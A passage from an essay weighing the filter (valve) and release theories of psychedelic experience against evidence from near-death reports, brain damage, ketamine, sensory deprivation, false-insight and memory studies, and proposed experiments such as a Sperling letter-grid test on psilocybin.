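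Kastrup thinks these cases defeat the release view. He argues that an injury might happen to destroy an inhibitor, but oxygen loss affects the whole brain, so it is hard to see how it could silence the inhibitory cells and still leave enough energy for richer activity elsewhere. But cells don't all fail together. Some inhibitory cells fire very fast and use a lot of energy, so they may fail early, and a brain running out of oxygen could briefly become overexcited before its activity drops. The pilots may also dream during recovery. Kastrup replies that recovery can't explain psychedelic trips, because people in scanners have reported them while the drug was acting. That is right, but recovery could still explain the pilots' dreams.

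Kastrup's source for near-death experiences is a Dutch study from 2001, in which the cardiologist Pim van Lommel and his colleagues interviewed 344 people after resuscitation. Only 62 of them (18%) reported such an experience, and people whose hearts had stopped for longer were no more likely to report one. If a weaker brain lets in more experience, we would expect more reports after longer arrests. However, a long arrest may also damage memory, which could hide such an effect.

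Kastrup is impressed by how alike the accounts sound. He puts a near-death survivor's description of feeling huge and all-encompassing next to the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor's description of her stroke: "I felt like a genie liberated from its bottle." Two passages chosen because they match can't show how often such accounts match. Nor does a match favour the idea that the brain acts as a valve over an explanation based on processes inside the brain. *This is your brain on death*, which compares one person's near-death experience with the same person's later experience on 5-MeO-DMT, a chemical relative of DMT, offers an explanation based on brain processes. It proposes that damage to more recently evolved parts of the cortex frees older structures that they had held in check, and that Taylor's stroke disabled her left hemisphere, which normally inhibits the right.

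### What most disturbances do

Kastrup selected his cases, but most brain damage takes away speech, memory, movement or sight without expanding experience. Even seizures, which have a reputation for causing religious visions, seldom seem to do so. When researchers questioned 98 people with epilepsy, 55% remembered some experience from their seizures, but none of their descriptions met the criteria for a mystical experience. Under deep anaesthesia, most people experience nothing that they can later report.

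Drugs that cause delirium contrast with LSD. Scopolamine and atropine, which occur in plants such as datura and deadly nightshade, block some of the receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical important for attention and memory. People who take too much may see insects on the wall or talk to a friend who isn't there. They usually believe in what they see, can't follow a real conversation, and remember little of it later. These are hallucinations in the strict sense, but hardly anyone calls the result an expansion of awareness, so hallucinating is not in itself a sign that a filter has opened.

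Kastrup could again reply that such people have experiences they can't report. Some may, since people who wake from ketamine anaesthesia often describe vivid dreams. But without the unreported cases, only a small fraction of impairments fit his pattern.

### LSD without eyes, and without a visual cortex

*Psychedelic drugs and perception* (Aday, Bloesch and Davoli, 2021) reviews a few old experiments in which people who already had damage to the visual system took LSD. One group consisted of 24 blind people, none of them blind from birth. Of the 16 who had spontaneous visual experiences, 13 saw things on LSD, while none of the other eight did. If LSD visions had no connection with the spontaneous ones, the chance that all 13 would be among the 16 is about 1 in 4,500.

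If LSD simply let visual experience in, it should also have caused visual experiences in some of the other eight people, who were just as blind. But in a group this small, finding no responders is compatible with a true response rate of up to about 30%. The original researchers concluded that LSD makes visions that the brain already produces more frequent and more intense.

Patients with damage to the occipital lobe, which contains the visual cortex, rarely had visions on LSD, and the effects they had were weak. Early LSD experiments like this one were often small and poorly controlled, but the result is what one would expect if the visions arise in the visual cortex.

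Losing the visual cortex causes blindness in part or all of the visual field, which is a problem for the transmission view. If the visual cortex restricted sight, people who lost it should see more. James could answer that the visual cortex transmits sight, so destroying it stops the transmission. Huxley's followers, who think that ordinary brain activity restricts experience, then need two kinds of brain tissue, one that restricts experience and one that transmits it, and they have to put the visual cortex in the second group. Kastrup usually explains a missing expansion by suggesting that the patient could not remember or report it. That explanation does not work here, because damage to the occipital lobe often leaves memory and speech intact, so these patients could have described a vision if they had had one.

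A defender who divides the brain this way is dividing it just as the release view does, into regions that inhibit and regions that they inhibit. The two views then differ only on whether the visual cortex produces visions or transmits them. Brain injuries can't settle that, because on either view the visions stop when the visual cortex is gone.

### Ketamine, silence and meditation

Some states resemble a trip more closely than delirium does, though they arise in different ways. Ketamine blocks a glutamate receptor and does not depend on the 5-HT2A receptor. At low doses, people may feel that they are floating or have left their bodies, and their brain signals become more diverse, as they do on LSD. One theory is that ketamine acts first on inhibitory cells, so the excitatory cells they restrain become more active. If so, ketamine and psilocybin might weaken the same restraint through different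 receptors. Neurospirituality Lab's *Scientists map the brain network behind self-transcendence* (2026) cites imaging studies of ketamine as independent support for the network found in the tumour patients. This support is modest, because the default mode network's activity changes in many states, including during mental arithmetic.

Sensory deprivation reduces the brain's input without impairing the brain. In experiments at McGill University in the 1950s, students lay for days in a quiet cubicle, wearing goggles that let in only blurred light. Many began to see patterns, and some saw whole scenes. These visions can be explained by the account of relaxed expectations, in which perception is an average of the sensory signal and the brain's guess, weighted by their precision. With almost no signal from the eyes, the precision of the signal falls, and the guess decides what the person sees.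 In REBUS, by contrast, psychedelics lower the precision of the guess. Opposite changes can therefore lead to visions, so a similar experience is poor evidence of a similar cause.

Evidence from meditation supports the same point about the frontal lobes. Van Elk and Snoek describe scans by the neuroscientist Andrew Newberg, who found less blood flow in the upper parietal lobes and more activity in prefrontal areas when meditators reached a peak experience of unity. In the veterans, by contrast, mystical experience was associated with prefrontal damage. The parietal finding agrees better with the tumour study, though Newberg saw it in the upper part of the lobe and Urgesi in the lower. Woollacott and Shumway-Cook (2020), in *The Mystical Experience and Its Neural Correlates*, also find that meditation, psilocybin and near-death experiences share a sense of expanded awareness, lasting changes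 in people's lives and some patterns in the brain. But researchers have mostly studied the three in different people, with different instruments.

### Comparing the routes in the same people

A better study would test several of these methods on the same volunteers. Suppose 40 people each attend five sessions in random order, with psilocybin, a low dose of ketamine, a small and safe dose of scopolamine, an hour without light or sound, and a placebo. EEG records their brain activity throughout. Every few minutes, a tone or a light touch prompts them to rate how clearly they feel the edge of their body and how vivid their experience is. These ratings are still self-reports, but the volunteers give them during the experience, which the tumour patients and the veterans did not.

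Researchers would train a computer model on the psilocybin sessions to predict, from brain activity, how strongly volunteers rated losing the sense of where their body ends. They would then test it on the other sessions. If it succeeded on ketamine and in the dark room, the three states would probably share a process. If it also predicted this loss on scopolamine, when volunteers felt just muddled, it would only be detecting impairment. Success on psilocybin alone would suggest separate mechanisms that people describe in similar words. Experienced meditators could form a second group, since researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of practice.

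To test whether the shared process causes the experience, researchers would have to interfere with it. The obvious target is the brake that Healey and colleagues propose at the back of the midline. If the brake is real, reducing its activity in a sober person should bring on a mild version of the experience, and keeping it active should weaken the effects of both psilocybin and ketamine. Ketanserin, which blocks the 5-HT2A receptor, should block psilocybin's effects but leave ketamine's largely unchanged. That would place the shared process somewhere after the receptor.

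A shared mechanism could still be a fault, so each session should also include Snyder's number task, which volunteers can repeat as often as necessary. Forty people are enough to detect an average change of half a standard deviation in either direction. If their guesses became more accurate on psilocybin and ketamine but less accurate on scopolamine, psilocybin and ketamine would be loosening something that normally makes people less accurate. If the guesses became less accurate on all three drugs, the shared mechanism would look like a fault.

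## Can reports of a richer experience be trusted?

All three views try to explain why people on psychedelics say they experienced more. William James had reason to be careful with such reports. In an 1882 essay, he described filling sheet after sheet with his revelations on nitrous oxide. They had seemed deeply rational to him at the time, but he admitted that to a sober reader they were "meaningless drivel".

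James still took such states seriously. *Knowing and being known* quotes his later remark that mystical experiences feel like states of knowledge and carry "a curious sense of authority for after-time". People who take psychedelics often describe the same feeling. According to Yaden and colleagues, the Mystical Experience Questionnaire includes it as the sense that the experience was extraordinarily real. A person can score highly on this measure whether or not the experience revealed anything.

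### Feeling insightful

Mason, Kuypers and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and deliberate creative cognition during and after psilocybin exposure*, measured the feeling of insight and a related ability in the same people. They gave 30 volunteers psilocybin (about 12 mg for someone weighing 70 kg) and 30 a placebo. Two hours later, the volunteers had 30 seconds to study each grid of pictures and find the one link between a picture in each row. Compared with an earlier drug-free session, the placebo group solved about 1.6 more grids and the psilocybin group 1 fewer, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations.

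Six hours after the dose, the volunteers rated three statements: "I felt very profound", "I had very original thoughts" and "I had insights into connections that had previously puzzled me". The psilocybin group agreed much more strongly, scoring 1.78 standard deviations higher, even though it had got worse at finding connections in picture puzzles. Both results could be accurate, since someone may understand her marriage better while doing worse at picture puzzles. But the team did not check whether the reported insights were correct.

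A high dose also makes ordinary things seem important. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* reports that half the volunteers in Stoliker's 62-person study later ranked the session, which they spent in an MRI scanner, among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. *The Hallucinogen Rating Scale* reports that ratings of meaningfulness distinguished psychedelics from every other class of drug compared, including stimulants, THC and dissociatives such as ketamine.

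In 2017, Katrin Preller and her colleagues tested directly whether LSD inflates meaning. Volunteers listened to music that they had earlier called meaningful, neutral or meaningless. On LSD, the meaningless pieces came to seem meaningful, and ketanserin, which blocks the 5-HT2A receptor, prevented this. The effect therefore depends on that receptor. A defender of the release view could still say that the volunteers heard something in the music they had previously missed, and their ratings can't rule that out.

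### Insights on demand

Experiments show that sober people can feel a sense of insight about something false. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022), 150 students read lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved anagrams. Some anagrams were designed to mislead them. For example, the letters of "endanger" can be scrambled to look a lot like "gardener". Students had an "aha" moment with a wrong answer on 37% of the misleading anagrams, compared with 7 to 9% of the others. They rated the intensity of these false insights at 5.8 out of 10 and that of their correct ones at 6.1, a real difference but too small to help them much in telling the two apart.

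A feeling of insight can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, showed people claims with the last word scrambled, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". People solved the anagram if they could, saw the finished claim ("illusion") and rated its truth from 1 to 12. In the first sample of 1,500, the average rating was 7.2 when the anagram had produced an aha moment and 6.4 when it had not, although solving an anagram gives no evidence about whether the claim is true.

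In a second experiment, a ten-second gap between the anagram and the claim removed the effect. This makes it hard to apply the result directly to psychedelics, because convictions from a trip can last for years. But a person on psilocybin may feel insightful for hours, so the feeling can coincide with whatever she thinks about during that time.

An aha moment is normally a good sign. *The Aha! Glow* notes that solutions that come with one are more often correct than solutions people work out step by step, and *What about False Insights?* found stronger feelings of pleasure and certainty with correct answers than with wrong ones. A drug could produce more real insights and still make aha moments less reliable. Suppose someone has 100 ideas, of which 20 are true. When she is sober, 60% of the true ideas and 5% of the false ones come with an aha, so 12 of her 16 aha moments (75%) are correct.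 If the drug raises these rates to 90% and 50%, she has 18 true insights but also 40 false ones, and only 31% of her aha moments are correct.

### Familiar things that never happened

Psychedelics seem to have a similar effect on recognition. Psychologists distinguish recollection, which brings back details such as where and when something happened, from familiarity, the bare feeling of having encountered something before. *Psilocybin and 2C-B at Encoding Distort Episodic Familiarity* (2024) describes an experiment in which 20 people looked at unpleasant, neutral and pleasant pictures on psilocybin, on 2C-B and on placebo, then took memory tests the next day, when they were sober. Recollection tended to be worse after either drug. People also claimed more often to recognise pictures they had never seen, especially emotional ones, because the pictures felt familiar.

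The evidence is mixed. *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory* found that experienced ayahuasca users had better memory without having more false memories, though the study was observational.

This matters for the release view because its defenders sometimes cite recovered memories. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* notes that early LSD researchers heard reports that mixed memory, fantasy and symbol, and that some patients reported remembering their own births or past lives. Clinicians recently reported that psilocybin had brought back dissociated memories of trauma in people with anorexia. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* replied that the memories might be accurate, but that the clinicians had shown neither that they were accurate nor that the patients had previously been unable to recall them.

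Carhart-Harris and Friston had such a patient in their own depression trial. They suggest treating apparent memories as "psychologically real", meaning that they fill a gap in the person's understanding. That may be wise in a clinic, but if their theory is that the drug releases memories from the limbic system, it matters a great deal whether the apparent memories are real.

### Expecting to be amazed

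People who sign up for a psychedelic trial usually know what is supposed to happen. In 2020 Jay Olson and his colleagues gave 33 people a placebo, told them it resembled psilocybin, and put them in a room with paintings, music and coloured lights, where actors pretended to feel the drug. Of the 33, 61% reported some effect, and several said the paintings moved.

Placebo groups are meant to control for this, but volunteers can usually tell that they have taken a psychedelic. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomised trials, in which fewer than a third of the research teams checked whether the blinding had worked. When they did check, volunteers and investigators had often guessed correctly which treatment had been given.

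Expectation doesn't explain every report. Jaeckel and colleagues' volunteers said that a very small dose of LSD made the world look blurrier, which someone hoping for wider perception would be unlikely to invent. *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research* points out that patients' hopes before treatment have been a poor predictor of who gets better, while suggestibility has predicted it. The link with suggestibility still supports the sceptic, because a suggestible person is also likely to pick up what a trip is supposed to be like.

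Expectation is also hard to subtract afterwards. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* separates "hype", the hopes people have before treatment, from the expectancy they form after it. Someone may come to expect great benefits because the trip was overwhelming, so a statistician who adjusted for that expectancy would also remove part of the drug's effect.

The wording of questionnaires also adds bias. Anyone who agrees with "I had insights into connections that had previously puzzled me" is saying that the insights were genuine. A volunteer whose insight turned out to be nonsense the next morning has no suitable answer to choose. Jaeckel's form asked how people felt "due to the study substance", including on placebo days.

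The Altered States of Consciousness scale also measures only increases, starting from "not more than usual". Suppose five volunteers have thoughts 30 points more original than usual and five have thoughts 30 points less original. The average change is zero. But the second five can only mark 0, so the group's average comes out at 15, and it looks as if the drug made people more original. Jaeckel's team avoided this problem for vision by using lines with "normal" in the middle, which let them detect the blur.

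### Which claims survive

A feeling of insight caused by a drug can still accompany a real insight. Coffee may keep a student awake until she sees how a proof works, and the proof is still valid. So we have to assess particular kinds of claim. In *Psychedelics: Recent Philosophical Discussions*, the philosopher Chris Letheby reviews attempts to do this, including his own work on how much knowledge psychedelics could give if nothing supernatural exists.

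Reports of gaining factual information by paranormal means on psychedelics do not hold up. Letheby quotes the cognitive scientist Benny Shanon, who has drunk a lot of ayahuasca and has felt telepathic on it. Shanon examined such reports carefully and found no evidence to support them.

Letheby also suspects that beliefs about a cosmic mind may be "comforting delusions". *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* adds a reason for suspicion. It reports that after psychedelic use, people moved away from the view that everything is physical, and some became more confident that mind is everywhere. If psychedelics only loosened beliefs, people should have become less sure of both views.

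Insights about oneself have better support. *Validation of the Psychological Insight Scale* notes that patients who report them often improve, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggested that the simplest explanation is that the insights are true. Letheby is more cautious, because a false but encouraging story about one's childhood, which he calls a "placebo insight", might help just as much. He gives two reasons to think that many of the insights are accurate anyway. Psychedelic states partly resemble mindfulness meditation, which seems to improve people's knowledge of their own minds. According to REBUS, the drug also weakens the fixed beliefs that keep people from seeing themselves clearly. He still wants patients to check their insights when sober.

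Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, objects that, on Letheby's own account, the same process changes beliefs about oneself and beliefs about the world. If we distrust the perception that a wall is drifting, we should also distrust an insight about one's father. Letheby answers that there is independent evidence that the drugs distort perception of the outside world, and no comparable evidence about self-knowledge. This defence seems weak, since the evidence is missing for lack of a test. Caporuscio suggests instead that some of these beliefs become true later because people act on them, so a man who decides on psilocybin that he is patient may become patient.

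Letheby's argument from REBUS also can't be used here, because REBUS is a release theory. It would be circular to trust the insights because REBUS is true and then offer them as evidence for release.

The most defensible claim is a more modest one from Letheby, who argues that a trip can acquaint people directly with two facts they may have known only in theory. The mind can do much more than it does on an ordinary day, and the usual sense of self can change or disappear. Questionnaire bias and false memory do little to undermine the first, because the experience is itself an example of what the mind can do. However, the first would be just as true if the drug disrupted the brain rather than releasing suppressed experience.

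### Seeing more than one can say

The doubt so far has been that people on psychedelics may overstate their experience. The hidden-experience form of the release view requires that sober people have experiences they don't report, and the best-known evidence for this is an experiment with letters.

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five, although they insisted they had seen more. Sperling then sounded a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to name, and they got about three of its four letters right. Since they could not have known which row he would choose, about three letters in every row, or nine in all, must still have been available. When the tone came a second later, almost all the advantage over naming letters without a tone was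 gone.

The philosopher Ned Block believes Sperling's volunteers. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what a state is like for the person, from access consciousness, in which information is available for speech and action. On his reading, the volunteers experienced nearly all the letters but could hold only about four in working memory long enough to name them, so experience "overflows" access.

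His critics reply that the volunteers clearly experienced a few letters and had a vague impression of a grid full of others. They say the remaining detail was in the brain but unconscious until the tone drew attention to it. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider tested the impression of having seen every letter by putting false letters in rows that people did not have to name. People still felt that they had seen only real ones. In a 2020 experiment by Michael Cohen and colleagues, people explored scenes in a virtual-reality headset while the edges of their view lost colour. Almost a third did not notice when less than 5% of the display was still in colour.

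These results show that people can have the impression of seeing more detail than they have taken in, even without a drug. They do not refute Block, because someone can experience a shape without registering that it is a false letter.

The hidden-experience view says that a sober woman looking at a blank wall is experiencing a golden lattice she can't report. This is possible if and only if Block is right that experience overflows report, but the view also requires much more than he claims. Sperling's volunteers could name the letters in any row when a tone cued them to, and they said unprompted that they had seen all the letters. The woman has no impression of a lattice, and no cue will get her to describe one.

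Defenders of the latent-capacity view can accept every criticism of Block, because on that view her report of a blank wall is complete.

### Comparing a trip with an ordinary day

A person who says that a trip was richer than normal life is comparing two memories, one of which she formed on the drug. Some philosophers think that such memory reports can fail on logical grounds alone. Metzinger asked how anyone could remember a state in which there was no self as an episode of her own life. Sascha Fink agrees that such a report is self-defeating if taken literally, and suggests that the self may have seemed to expand until it included everything. Raphaël Millière disagrees, because an experience can happen to a person without including a sense of self.

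Millière seems right about the logic, but it is still hard in practice to trust these reports. If psychedelics weaken recollection and strengthen feelings of familiarity and meaning, a person may remember few details but have a strong impression that they mattered. Questionnaires make this worse, because volunteers often fill them in hours later and describe the peak of the trip.

Ratings during the trip avoid some of this, but they rely on the person's memory of normal experience. Asking her to match the colour of a curtain to a set of colour samples doesn't help either. If the drug makes every colour look stronger, the samples will look stronger too, and she will pick the same one she would pick sober.

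Researchers could test whether LSD changes how colours look, or only how people describe them, by having volunteers see a colour in one state and match it from memory in the other. Suppose LSD makes colours look 20% more saturated. A volunteer who sees a patch with a saturation of 50 while sober and matches it the next day on LSD should choose about 42, because 42 now looks like 50. If she sees the patch on LSD and matches it when sober, she should choose 60. If the drug only makes people readier to say "more vivid", both matches should stay near 50. Memory for colours drifts overnight, so the same volunteers would also have to do the task with placebo on both days.

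### Rating and performance on the same letters

The matching task deals with vividness. To test whether people take in more, a study would need to have them rate what they see and test them on it at the same moment, with the same stimuli. The closest experiment so far is by Vejmola and colleagues, who asked people to judge whether pictures were moving. Those who judged worst at the peak of the drug's effects also scored higher for boundlessness and visionary experience, with correlations of about 0.65 and 0.62. If such scores measured better access to the world, these people should have judged better. But the experiment had only 15 participants, and those with more of the drug in their blood did worse, so a higher drug level may have both impaired their judgments and raised their scores.

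Sperling's grid would make a better test. Volunteers would see it many times on placebo and on 5 or 10 mg of psilocybin. In some rounds they would name every letter they could, and in others a tone would indicate which row to name. After each round they would say how many letters they had seen clearly. Some grids would hold only four or eight letters, and some none, to show how the number reported relates to the number actually shown in each state.

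If the drug lets in more sensory information, the number of letters available after the tone should rise above nine. If it lets people report more of what they already experience, they should name more than four or five letters without the tone, while the number available with it stays about the same. If it only inflates the sense of richness, people should say they saw more, even with the four-letter grids, but do no better, with or without the tone. Given how psychedelics affect attention, people will most likely name fewer letters, and the interesting result would then be how many they say they saw.

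Nobody can score a vision seen with closed eyes in this way, but some reports of visions can be checked against the cortical model of geometric patterns. People who had never heard of the model could draw any honeycomb patterns they saw, once during the trip and again a week later. If the cells in the first drawings got larger towards the edges at the rate the model predicts, that would be good evidence that people were describing what they saw. If the later drawings were tidier or grander, the difference would measure what memory had added.
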